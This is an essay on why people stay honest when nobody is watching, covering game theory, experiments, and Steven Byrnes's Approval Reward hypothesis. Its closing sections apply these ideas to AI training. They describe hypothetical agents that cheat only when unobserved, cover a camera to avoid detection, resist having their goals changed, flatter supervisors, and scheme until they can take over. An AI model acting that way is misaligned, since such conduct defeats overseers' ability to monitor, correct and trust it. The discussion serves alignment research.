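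A helper who looks in the box will stay honest in an ordinary week but steal the £300 in the week of the fair, because the job is worth less than £300 to him. If the farmer gains £5 from each honest week and loses £300 when he steals, she loses an average of £25.50 a week (0.9 × £5 − 0.1 × £300 = −£25.50), so she would rather have no helper than one who looks.

However, she can choose to keep a helper only as long as he is honest and never looks in the box. If he looks, he will lose the job anyway, so he may as well steal whatever is there. That brings him 0.9 × £40 + 0.1 × £300 = £66 on average, the same as stealing without looking. Since this is less than the £100 he gets by staying honest, he does better to leave the box shut.

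In general, let a be what player 1 gets from a round of cooperation, p the chance that the temptation is small, and c₁ and c₂ the small and large temptations. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a / (1 − w) > p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂,

as long as player 2 would lose on average from a partner who gives in to large temptations. If player 1 always looked, he would have to resist even the largest temptation, which requires a / (1 − w) > c₂. In the example, £100 is more than £66 but less than £300, so honesty is possible only if the helper doesn't look. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak found that populations can also arrive at this equilibrium through learning or natural selection.

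Bénabou and Tirole explained the taboos on considering certain things by self-image, whereas the model explains them by trust. A voter who refuses to ask how much his vote would sell for is one his friends can trust. The two explanations are compatible, since such refusals may have evolved because being trusted is an advantage, while the voter himself only feels that asking would be beneath him.

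Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea in 2016. Participants could help someone at a cost to themselves, and could check the exact cost before deciding. Another person then chose how much money to entrust to them. Participants were more likely to help without checking when this person would find out whether they had checked. Those who helped without checking were entrusted with more money and proved more trustworthy, returning more of it. A second experiment, which measured how long people spent considering the cost, had similar results.

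When people avoid checking the cost of helping because someone is watching, it looks like planning for approval. A helper who does this will check once the observer has gone. But the people who hadn't checked also behaved better afterwards, in a game where returning the money earned them nothing. Helping without checking was therefore real evidence of good character, although some people were putting on a show.

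The model assumes the farmer can see whether the helper looked. In real life she has to guess from his hesitation, his questions or what he lets slip over the years. If she can guess fairly well, the safest way for him to seem uninterested in stealing is to be uninterested. If she can't, a man who fakes honesty well will do better than an honest one, and the model no longer explains what people do when they are completely alone.

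### Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. Someone who believes what she says shows no signs of lying. She also doesn't have to keep two versions of the story in mind, and if others discover the truth, they may blame her less. Applied to morality, the hypothesis is that people evolved to believe in their own goodness because this helps them convince others of it.

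Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested the general idea in two experiments with 688 participants in total. After a difficult mental task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, all participants stated in private how well they thought they had done, and the half who could earn money by persuading others were more overconfident. Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance. Those whose confidence rose because of lucky feedback were more persuasive afterwards.

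The results support both parts of the hypothesis. People became more confident when they had someone to persuade, and that confidence made them more persuasive. But the experiments concerned performance on a task, so they don't show that people inflate their view of their own honesty for the same reason.

A more serious problem is that the hypothesis explains flattering beliefs, not good conduct. It better explains why some dictators don't press the button than why people put coins in the honesty box, and it can explain private honesty only if there are limits to what people can make themselves believe.

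### Is there anything to explain?

Some critics think that anonymous generosity is mostly a product of the laboratory. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues argue that participants who contribute to a common fund are confused about how to earn the most money. In one of their experiments, people contributed to a fund they shared with computers much as they did with human partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that the economist Colin Camerer, in a reply, criticized the methods and said the findings conflict with many other results. They add that confusion is unlikely to explain simpler experiments in which people just choose how much money they and someone else will receive. A sizeable share of participants in those experiments still give up some money.

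Krasnow and Delton make a different criticism. They accept that people in these experiments are generous, but argue that human evolution never prepared people for complete anonymity. Men are attracted to women who use contraception, they point out, and nobody concludes that sexual attraction didn't evolve for reproduction. Likewise, gifts to anonymous strangers don't show that evolution favoured giving without any return. This criticism applies to what some researchers infer from the experiments. It doesn't dispute the participants' motive to give, since someone who gives away $3 does lose $3.

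People also behave this way outside the laboratory. Krasnow and Delton mention travellers who tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and *Why humans might help strangers* lists people who give up a seat on a bus or help a parent carry a pram downstairs. But other people can see these acts, so the lost wallets are better evidence.

Nobody shared the free casino chips at the bus stops in Las Vegas, which is harder to reconcile with these explanations. The person standing nearby could see everything and might have turned up again, so the error-cost model and the spillover hypothesis both predict at least some sharing. Learned norms fit better, because hardly anyone grows up with a rule about sharing a windfall with a stranger at a bus stop.

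## How might an imagined audience become a motive of its own?

Evolution may have favoured people who stay honest when they are alone, but that doesn't explain what makes honesty attractive to the traveller as she reaches for her purse. In late 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safe, proposed that people have an innate reward for seeming to be well regarded by those they like or admire, and that they can get some of it just by imagining the other person's reaction. He calls this *Approval Reward*. On his account, the traveller may pay partly because she briefly pictures how her grandmother would look at her if she could see, and finds the picture pleasant even though she doesn't expect her grandmother to hear about it.

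Byrnes published the idea in blog posts and admits that some of it is speculation. It is still worth explaining in detail because it proposes specifically how a motive that began with other people could keep working without them.

### From a real audience to an imagined one

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes rewards, innate drives and desires, which are easily confused. A *reward* is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward in this sense. An *innate drive* is the inborn circuit that sends such signals. A *desire* is learned. Whatever a person was thinking of just before the signal arrived comes to seem good, and she starts to want it for its own sake, though she stops wanting it if it no longer predicts reward.

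Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit responds to other people's feelings. What it rewards depends on whether your brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person seems to be thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
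| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The signals are stronger when the other person seems important. Byrnes thinks this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Byrnes explains warm glow by separating approval from sympathy. With sympathy alone, a helper should feel relief when her friend stops suffering and return to how she felt before. People often feel better than that after helping, and Byrnes attributes the difference to Approval Reward.

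A thought alone can trigger the reward. Suppose someone important said something puzzling to you an hour ago, and you only now realize it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure now, although nothing has happened except a thought. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a spider, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. He therefore thinks that the brain learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider, and that those thoughts can then set off the unpleasant signal.

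The pleasure of real approval could spread to imagined approval in the same way. Byrnes calls imagined approval a faint echo, but it is still a reward signal, so the brain doesn't unlearn the wish for it when no real approval follows. If the wish depended on actual praise, it would fade at a stall where nobody praises anyone.

Byrnes extends this to self-image. Feeling a pain in one's knee is different from thinking of oneself as a person with a bad knee, because the second thought involves seeing oneself from the outside. He argues that thoughts about oneself generally carry some sense of how one looks to others, so they feel good or bad largely according to what one's friends and idols admire. For example, a woman might like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire people who love the outdoors, she will think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a bad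 habit. If they admire well-read people, she will say that she loves books but is too restless to finish them. She may enjoy each activity just as much in both cases, but her friends' views change which one she makes an effort to do and wishes she wanted more.

People can therefore reward themselves at any moment by imagining how someone else sees them. Byrnes suspects that many do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When somebody he respects praises one of his posts, for example, he gets an urge to reread it, and he eventually realized that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph. The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and introspection is a poor guide to something people supposedly don't notice.

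This differs from the explanations of self-image in earlier sections. Byrnes rejects the idea of a special instinct for self-deception as implausible given how the brain works. He also doesn't need people to be unsure of their own character, as Bénabou and Tirole do. A pill that erased the afternoon would remove their selfish traveller's reason to pay, but it makes no difference if Byrnes is right, because the pleasure comes as she pays. Her imagined audience is also hard to cheat. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he points out that friends can't read a person's mind but her own reward system can. The traveller's real grandmother might be impressed by the sound of a button dropping into the honesty box, but the imagined one knows that it is a button. (Smith's impartial spectator knows it too.)

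### Saving for a car

Byrnes thinks that when people seem to do something unpleasant now for the sake of something pleasant later, they usually get enough pleasure now to outweigh the unpleasantness. Someone saving to buy a car in three months may dislike going without a night out, but on the same day she feels proud of saving, and she enjoys telling her friends how the fund is growing or imagining telling them. He says the same about an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years. The student has never been a doctor, so no past experience of the job can have taught her to want the class.

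Both descriptions predict that the saver will save, but their predictions differ if her circumstances change. Suppose her friends come to regard cars as shameful, though she needs one as much as before. Saving should become harder if she relied on pride, but not if she was only planning for the car. Or suppose an aunt promises to give her the car. A planner should be delighted, while a proud saver might also feel a little cheated.

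shuming hu, a reader of the post, objected that saving may feel good at once because it brings a goal closer, whether or not anybody approves. The commenter's ageing parents had started to exercise, and their child's approval was only part of the reason.

Byrnes's own theory strengthens this objection. If the thought of an absent spider can be unpleasant, the thought of driving the car can be pleasant, which gives the saver an immediate reward that involves no audience. He also accepts that people can do something unrewarding if they consciously keep its purpose in mind, as when they go upstairs to fetch a sweater. A saver with a picture of the car on her fridge seems to be doing much the same. Byrnes says only that the pleasure "usually" comes from Approval Reward, but the example gives little reason to think it usually does.

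Byrnes also supports this with the example of people who take a highly paid job in order to give the money to charity. Those who first hear of this tend to assume that the person really wants the perks and status. He infers that we expect anyone who starts a long plan to be getting approval for the first step. But the obvious attractions of a well-paid job give people a simpler reason to be suspicious. Onlookers' assumptions are also weak evidence of a person's actual motive.

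A perfect planner would have no use for Approval Reward, since she could seek approval only when it helped her. Asked why evolution would have produced it, Byrnes replied that people are often poor planners, especially when they are young. He compares approval with pain. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the injuries will harm them later. An inborn dislike of pain protects the rest of us better than reasoning would, and an inborn wish for approval may win us allies in the same way. The disadvantage is that we also want approval where it brings us nothing. On this view, the £2 the traveller leaves at an empty stall is a small part of what she loses by having that wish.

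### Why not just fool the person one admires?

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes a man called Alex who greatly admires Hugh and would love Hugh to think well of him. Hugh values honesty, and Alex could trick him into believing that he is honest. If Alex were planning only to win Hugh's approval, he would go ahead with the trick. But as he considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad now, even though it would win the real Hugh's approval later. Other considerations may still outweigh that feeling.

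One commenter suggested that Alex may be thinking of the long run, because Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. If so, Alex is afraid of discovery, and that fear should go away once he is certain that Hugh will never know. Byrnes thinks that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He accepts that this motive comes from a lifetime of other people's approval, but says it is "definitely NOT the same as consequentialist planning to maximize future approval".

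Another commenter doubted that imagined approval matters much in practice, because the people he had in mind, who work on philosophy and long-term strategy, mainly want the approval of actual humans. Byrnes replied that he is interested in what brains can do, so it is enough for him if a few people sometimes act for imagined approval. That is a fair answer for his purposes, but it doesn't show how much private honesty the motive explains. If the motive moved only a few people, it could not account for the many who paid for newspapers or returned wallets.

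The same commenter worried that nothing would correct an imagined approver who approved of the wrong things. One reader of Byrnes's earlier post reported something similar. This person had been "pathologically selfless", deliberately replaced the imagined approver with a fictional character, and then began to feel proud of doing things for selfish benefit. This is a single anonymous account that nobody can check, but it is what the hypothesis would predict.

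Byrnes also considers whether people feel any pull to follow a norm when nobody will ever see them break it. He thinks they clearly do, at least in the short term, though the pull may be very small. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though she knows it can't get out. Similarly, knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately stop a person from feeling bad about breaking a norm, because the situation still resembles others in which they were caught.

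The comparison with a fear of spiders doesn't fit private honesty perfectly. Fears often fade when nothing bad happens. Some of the Zurich students may have lost their caution this way by their second die roll, but others stayed honest. Honest people also don't usually want to lose their honesty, while most people would be glad to lose a fear of spiders. Byrnes's account of self-image explains this better, since a person can imagine her friends admiring her wish to be honest as well as what she does.

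The pull can also fail altogether. Byrnes lists five situations in which other people's disapproval doesn't hurt, and a traveller who wanted free plums could bring about any of them:

- She isn't thinking about the other person. The traveller can concentrate on her walk.
- She thinks about him, but not as a person. She can tell herself that the stall belongs to "the farm".
- She sees him as an enemy. She can decide that he overcharges.
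- She sees him as unimportant.
- She believes that he approves when he doesn't. She can tell herself that he would rather see the plums eaten than left to rot.

Because disapproval is unpleasant, Byrnes expects people to avoid thinking about others disapproving of them. This suggests another reason some dictators don't press the button that would show the stranger's payoffs. They may just be keeping an unhappy or disapproving stranger out of mind, rather than avoiding evidence about themselves. Byrnes thinks sympathy has the same effect, since it is painful to think about someone who is suffering. He suggests that people sometimes keep paying attention anyway, partly because they like to imagine being seen as compassionate.

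### Brain scans of people giving

Byrnes places his circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Nobody has identified the cell groups he proposes, and he says the ones that mark people as friends or enemies are probably among hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied, especially in humans. Brain scans of people giving money have mostly drawn attention to a different region, the striatum, which responds to many kinds of reward. These scans can help show whether approval is rewarding, but not whether the reward comes from his circuit.

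Keise Izuma and colleagues (2010) scanned people as they chose between donating money to charity and keeping it, sometimes in front of observers. People donated more often when they were observed, and part of the striatum was especially active before they donated in public. This fits Approval Reward, but also every other theory that says people enjoy approval. The same area was especially active when people kept the money with nobody watching, and the scans provided no clear evidence that private generosity is rewarding. Byrnes could reply that a weak reward from imagined approval is hard to detect beside the pleasure of keeping money.

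William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while some of the money went to a food bank. Sometimes the women chose whether to give, in conditions designed to keep their choices private, and sometimes the money was taken like a tax. Brain areas associated with reward responded even to the compulsory payments, for which the women could take no credit. That suggests they cared about the people the food bank helps. The response was greater when they gave voluntarily, which could reflect pride, but people may also enjoy having a choice, and those who are free to refuse tend to give only when they want to. The experiment did not record whether the women were imagining an audience.

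### Children and imagined watchers

Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching than when they were alone. Chimpanzees behaved the same either way. The result shows that children care about a real audience by age five, as Byrnes would expect, but it doesn't show whether they care about an imagined one. If anything, the children who stole when alone show that an imagined audience can have little influence at that age.

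Genyue Fu and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing private conduct. They told some preschoolers that their classmates had called them good, then left them alone with a guessing game in which they could cheat. By the age of five, children who had heard this cheated less than those who had not. They may have imagined their classmates' disappointment, but they may also have feared that the experimenter would find out, or have started to think of themselves as good.

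In another experiment, Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram (2011) told children that an invisible person called Princess Alice was in the room. The story deterred cheating mainly among those who believed it, which looks like ordinary fear of a witness. An experiment would support Byrnes only if people responded to an audience they knew was absent.

Mark Baldwin and colleagues (1990) tried something similar with adults, flashing photographs too briefly for people to notice them. Graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after a picture of their department's scowling chairman than after one of a friendlier colleague. Practising Catholics rated themselves lower after a disapproving picture of the Pope than after one of a disapproving stranger. As Byrnes would predict, the effect depended on whether the face belonged to somebody who mattered to the participant. But the studies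 were small, they measured opinions rather than good conduct, and many later findings based on unnoticed cues have failed to replicate.

### People who respond less to an audience

If Approval Reward produces private good conduct, people with weak Approval Reward should behave worse when alone. Izuma and colleagues (2011) asked a small group of autistic adults to make real donations with and without an observer. The observer didn't change how much they gave, whereas other adults gave more when watched. Cage and colleagues (2013) replicated this result, but also found that autistic adults gave more to an observer who would later have a chance to give to them, though the effect was smaller than in other adults. Autistic people can evidently take an observer into account, so these results don't show that they are indifferent to what others think.

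Byrnes's theory also makes no clear prediction here. He suspects that some autistic people react so strongly to other people's attention that they learn to avoid it. An observer might have little effect on them either because the reward is weak or because they have learned to shut out the attention. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, and they don't show whether an imagined audience affects autistic adults when they are alone.

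Psychopathy should be a better test. Byrnes suggests that what people usually call sociopathy comes from unusually low physiological arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but leave hunger and other drives intact. A meta-analysis by Michael Lorber (2004) found lower skin conductance, a common measure of arousal, in people with psychopathic traits. Byrnes also cites the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal for pity, and explains that they do so because it works well and they don't mind how it makes them look. These findings fit his theory, but low arousal could also make people less afraid of punishment.

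Nobuhito Abe, Joshua Greene and Kent Kiehl (2018) measured private honesty more directly, in a game where 67 prisoners could win money by predicting coin tosses. In some rounds the prisoners had to record each prediction beforehand, and in others they could cheat by claiming after the toss that they had guessed correctly. Prisoners with stronger psychopathic traits didn't cheat more often, but they showed less activity in a brain area associated with conflict when they behaved dishonestly, which suggests that they found it easier. The lower activity fits a weaker inner disapproval, but the lack of extra cheating is a problem for the idea that this disapproval keeps people honest. Prisoners in general cheated a lot, though, so the study is limited evidence about psychopathy in the wider population.

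### Can anything count against the idea?

A reader of *6 reasons* complained that if Approval Reward can explain saving for a car, it can be stretched to explain almost anything, and that it was unclear how its predictions would differ from other theories'. The complaint has some merit, because a theory with enough drives can accommodate most behaviour. For example, when another reader asked why sociopaths often seek status if they don't care about approval, Byrnes plausibly answered that they may want dominance, which he attributes to a separate drive, or may want prestige for what it brings them.

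In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes Approval Reward as a name for one cluster of the thoughts and situations that set off the underlying circuit, and he accepts that its boundaries are loose. He grants that thoughts about oneself can feel good for non-social reasons, and claims only that people's endorsed desires come mostly from approval. So a climber who is proud of a route that nobody else knows or cares about doesn't refute him. But without a way to identify non-social pride in advance, one can always say that she was imagining some climber she admires.

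Research on pride gives the social explanation some support. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) asked people in 16 countries about 25 acts and traits. Some rated how proud they would feel of each one, and others rated how highly they would regard someone else for it. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.82 across the countries, so pride closely follows what other people value. But a person who values generosity for its own sake will admire it in others and be proud of it in herself, so the correlation doesn't show that she is imagining other people's approval.

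A stronger test would change only whose reaction people imagine. Researchers could ask participants whom they admire and what those people value, then have some participants think about one of those people before a private die roll. If Byrnes is right, participants should be more honest after thinking about someone who values honesty than after thinking about someone they admire equally who values cunning. A general reminder of honesty could have the same effect, so another group would need to think about an honest person they don't admire.

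### How is this different from self-esteem?

Mark Leary and his colleagues proposed in 1995 that self-esteem is a gauge of how likely other people are to accept us. According to this *sociometer theory*, a person ultimately needs acceptance, and she feels bad about herself when she is at risk of rejection. In one of their experiments, people who were left out of a group felt worse about themselves if they thought the others had chosen to exclude them, but not if they thought the choice was random.

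Later evidence is mixed. Two large meta-analyses in 2009 reached different conclusions about whether rejection in the laboratory lowers self-esteem. In a study by Leary and colleagues (2003), people who said others' opinions didn't affect how they felt about themselves were affected about as much as everyone else. This result supports the suspicion, which Byrnes shares, that people underestimate how much an audience matters to them.

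The two theories agree that feelings about oneself have social roots, and both could be true. Leary can explain why the traveller would feel ashamed of secretly taking the plums, because it is the kind of thing that would get her rejected if people knew. But if self-esteem is a gauge of acceptance, it is useful only if it is accurate, so a deed that certainly won't affect how anyone treats her should have little effect on it. Byrnes expects her to enjoy imagined approval even when it doesn't predict how anyone will treat her. He says the person she imagines could be Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom can include her in a social group or exclude her from one.

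The difference would be clearest if all the traveller's living friends thought paying at empty stalls was foolish, while her late grandmother always insisted on it. Under sociometer theory, she would have little reason to feel better about herself for paying. If Byrnes is right, she may still feel proud, as long as she admired her grandmother more than she admires her friends.

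## Would an artificial agent trained by reward acquire such a motive?

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer system called an agent tries out actions, and a formula called the reward function scores the results. Training then adjusts the agent to choose high-scoring actions more often. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in a similar way, but he doesn't expect an artificial agent trained like this to care how it behaves when nobody can find out.

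In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives the example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when she notices it following a rule. He expects the robot to want to be noticed following rules, and to break them when it can do so unnoticed, though the owner might hope it will come to take pride in following them. (Here, "wanting" something means choosing actions that are likely to bring it about.) The owner has to press the button secretly because a robot that saw her do it might learn to want the button pressed, and eventually grab it.

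### Why the reward misses pride

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all the reward functions that AI researchers use are behaviourist. A program that learns a video game gets its reward from the score. Many chatbots get theirs from a second program, trained on human ratings to score the text of an answer. Neither reward depends on how the agent thinks of itself, whereas the traveller's does if Byrnes is right that she gets a little reward from picturing how her grandmother would see her.

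A behaviourist reward also can't distinguish honesty from dishonesty that nobody detects. Suppose a robot visits the fruit stall 100 times in training, and a camera is running on half the visits. The robot loses 2 points each time it pays, and 10 each time the camera films it leaving without paying. In total, it loses 200 points by always paying and 500 by never paying. If it can tell when the camera is running and pays only then, it loses 100, so training favours that behaviour. If the reward function also takes away 3 points whenever the robot thinks of itself as having left without paying, then paying only on camera loses 250 points, and the robot does best by always paying.

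Trainers could set traps by making the camera appear to be off. Byrnes thinks the robot would get better at spotting them. He compares it to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escapes but will still leave if a riot opens the gates. The comparison is less convincing because the prisoner, unlike the robot, had the forbidden desire before any punishment began. Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a wish to steal during training because some thefts will go undetected and raise its score. Whether it does depends on how often that happens, and he grants that his argument isn't conclusive, since training doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour.

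He also doesn't expect training to settle on "always pay" just because it is the simpler rule. Programs can already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

### Two agents at the honesty box

Suppose that training has produced two robots. The first plans to win approval and loses 10 points if somebody sees it leave without paying. The second gets its reward from how it sees itself, and loses 3 points if it leaves without paying, whether or not anyone sees. Each robot loses 2 points when it pays.

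| Chance of being seen | First robot's average loss if it doesn't pay | What the first robot does | Second robot's loss if it doesn't pay | What the second robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Pays | 3 | Pays |
| 25% | 2.5 | Pays | 3 | Pays |
| 10% | 1 | Doesn't pay | 3 | Pays |
| 0% | 0 | Doesn't pay | 3 | Pays |

The first robot stops paying when the chance of detection falls below 20%, while the second pays even when it is certain that it is alone. An owner who tested them only at higher chances of detection couldn't tell them apart.

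The first robot is sometimes more honest than the second. If paying means losing 4 points, the first robot still pays when the chance of being seen is 50%, because it would lose 5 points on average by leaving without paying. The second never pays, because its self-image is worth only 3 points.

The robots would also look for different ways to avoid paying. If the first could throw a cloth over the camera and lose only half a point, it would do so and take the plums, even in cases where it used to pay. The cloth would not help the second robot. But if that robot could leave the price card face down and lose only 1 point of self-image because it never learned the price, it would do that instead of paying.

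### Preferences about one's own desires

People have preferences about their own desires. Someone may want sweets and wish she didn't, or dislike homework and wish she liked it. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that a planner's preferences about its desires simply serve the goals it already has. The main effect of wanting something is to make getting it more likely, so an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until it succeeds.

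In his view, human preferences about desires mostly come from Approval Reward instead. People want to have the desires that their friends and idols would admire.

Byrnes concludes that a planner will try to preserve its goals, but a person often won't. A programmer who gave the cancer agent a new goal would make a cure less likely, so the agent has a reason to stop him. People mostly accept that their values will change as they grow older, as long as their friends and idols would admire the change. But few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, whatever their friends thought. Byrnes himself recognises some exceptions. Someone who hopes to impress real people next year has the same reason as a planner to keep that hope, and a person's desires affect whom she admires, which can make those desires slightly harder to change.

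He also thinks that the wish for approval makes people willing to accept correction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that if normal people were trying to help some creatures who really disliked the help, the people would try something else. A planner whose only goal was the creatures' health would have no reason to stop unless their dislike made the treatment less effective. But the wish for approval also leads people to feign ignorance of problems, sugar-coat bad news and flatter, as Byrnes notes in *Social drives 2* (2025). An AI system with the same motive might accept correction and still tell its supervisors only what they liked to hear.

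Byrnes's third example is social norms. He argues that institutions work because something like 99% of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them, so the honest police officers, judges and tax officials can deal with the rest. If AI agents lacked this motive, rules would have to withstand agents always looking for a way round them, including the agents responsible for enforcement. The 99% is a rough guess, and it can only refer to people who feel some pull towards norms, since many of the Zurich students lied about their die rolls.

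An agent with this motive could still be unpredictable. People sometimes change their behaviour a great deal after thinking about who they want to be, and Byrnes expects an AI with Approval Reward to do the same. It might change even more than people do, because it could have better ways to alter itself. By contrast, he expects a planner that reflected in the same way to keep its old goals and find better ways to pursue them.

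### Which kinds of AI might have it?

Byrnes gives a different answer for each of three kinds of AI. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. Since people have Approval Reward, he isn't surprised that the models often behave as though they have it too. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or fragile and will break down in more capable models. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't believe that language models will lead to human-level general intelligence. (Experiments can test whether the resemblance survives when a model believes that nobody is watching.)

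He thinks the case is clearer for reinforcement learners that don't start from human text. They will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function.

The last kind is the *utility maximiser*, an idealised agent that ranks outcomes and always picks the action with the best expected result. Byrnes doesn't see how Approval Reward could fit this framework under the usual assumptions and still have the effects it has in people. If the ranking included the agent's own thoughts, the agent would plan to have whichever thoughts ranked highest, and it might manage that without behaving well.

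The first two kinds overlap, because developers also train language models by reinforcement. Byrnes takes this up in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that an AI can accomplish difficult things only by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless, or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already written down, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search. For example, an agent that searches for any way to make people happy may drug them by force.

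One reader suggested that a language model could become a powerful planner and keep the humanlike goals it started with. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of models sealed in a box for thousands of years, inventing new sciences as humanity did. He argues that the choice of which new ideas to keep must ultimately depend on their results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

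The reader answered that humans in the box would also choose ideas by their results without losing their social instincts, so a good enough imitation of humans might do the same. Even if Byrnes is right, his example shows only that the human influence could disappear eventually, not how much would remain after the training developers actually use.

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (June 2026) still held that there are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be scheming and ruthless unless somebody makes a breakthrough in preventing it.

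### Is a ruthless planner the natural default?

Some readers of *6 reasons* rejected its starting point. One argued that humans, the only general intelligence anyone has observed, are deeply social. This reader thought that supporters of a theory that predicts intelligent beings will be ruthless should have to defend that prediction before treating human kindness as an oddity. The reader also doubted that an AI could understand people well enough to manipulate them without acquiring some empathy.

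Byrnes replied that people often understand others without caring about them. He estimates that about 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, and even the rest can use their understanding of people against an enemy. Jailers lock the doors because they know that prisoners want to leave, and torturers depend on knowing that their victims have feelings. This is good evidence that an AI could understand people without caring about them. It is weaker evidence that caring requires a special reward, because people might also be able to switch off learned compassion.

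He also replies that a search for high-scoring actions is ruthless unless something restrains it. Researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant often found that a program achieved its literal objective in a way nobody had intended. Those cases support his claim about systems that maximise a simple score. But most people also plan and care about results without being ruthless, so his prediction also depends on the claim that their restraint comes from innate social rewards that programmers don't know how to copy.

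Another reader expected commercial pressure to solve the problem, because few companies want a frightening product. Byrnes gave three reasons to doubt this:

- A capable schemer would behave well until it could safely do otherwise.
- Developers could make money from a system with bad motives until it became powerful enough to take over.
- Some researchers will build impressive systems even if there is no profit in it.

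The first is the most serious. A shop would be equally satisfied with either robot in the example as long as customers were often around.

### Could life among others produce it?

One reader suggested that an intelligent agent might develop something like Approval Reward on its own. No agent can foresee everything, so "do what my community would approve of" could be a good rule even when nobody seems to be watching. Byrnes answered that intelligent agents learn when a rule doesn't apply. He used to follow a rule of wearing boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason for it, he does better by sometimes leaving them off. A planner that could never be sure it was alone would keep paying at the stall, as most of the agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations kept cooperating, but it would stop if it had a guarantee of secrecy it could trust.

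Approval from others might also shape an agent as it learns. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have served as reward and punishment since early in human history and have helped pass on norms. Artificial agents that trained together might pass on norms in the same way. However, the paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, so a robot that always pays when a camera is running would count as following one, even if it doesn't pay when unobserved.

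Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* proposes predicting the results of training by looking for motives that lead to behaviour that gets those same motives selected. Pride in honesty can meet this condition. If a robot never has a profitable chance to cheat unseen during training, pride and the wish to look honest earn the same score, so training favours neither. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise warns against concentrating on AI systems that want reward for its own sake, because closely related motives are at least as plausible. But when the robot could cheat unseen on half its 100 visits, the robot that always paid scored 100 points less than the one that paid only on camera, so training would work against pride in that case.

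Human evolution is the best reason to think that such a motive can arise without a designer. Natural selection acted only on what people did and how many descendants they left, but if Byrnes is right, it still produced a reward that depends on thoughts. It did this by changing the reward function over many generations, whereas programmers usually write the reward function and train the agent on it.

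Developers could perhaps imitate evolution by letting agents with different reward functions interact and copying the successful ones. This might produce honest agents or convincing frauds, depending on how well the agents could detect one another's motives. Frank's argument about conscience also depends on people being able to detect motives. Byrnes mentions a related possibility, that an agent whose mind others can read would benefit from having desires they like. He thinks this might in principle avoid many of the usual problems, but says it has its own problems.

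### Is human self-image worth copying?

If programmers did learn to build such a reward, they would be copying a motive that people often evade. In dictator games, for example, some dictators seem to protect their self-image by not finding out how their choices affect the other player. An AI system that wanted to think well of itself might likewise avoid checking whether its work was harming anyone.

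A reader asked Byrnes whether his case against behaviourist rewards also applies to any imperfect reward that responds to thoughts. He agreed that it applies to at least some such rewards. Suppose a reward function punishes a robot for thinking "I am leaving without paying". The robot may learn to pay, or it may learn to think "the farmer wouldn't mind" and take the plums without paying.

Byrnes has "strong concerns that Approval Reward won’t work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), though he doesn't claim to have proved that it can't. One of his readers worried that a capable system might alter itself to get more reward, or deceive the people whose approval it was supposed to want. Another pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and that a very capable system might care just as little about human approval. *Social drives 2* describes a similar problem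 among powerful people, who can choose their company and often surround themselves with flatterers.

There are practical obstacles too. Researchers haven't worked out in detail how Approval Reward operates in people, and an AI system doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Byrnes thinks it may be a good idea to improve on the human version by making the system treat everyone as a friend, so that it never enjoys anyone's suffering. But he suspects that the human circuit works partly by briefly simulating other people's feelings, which a system that lacked a major human emotion might do badly.

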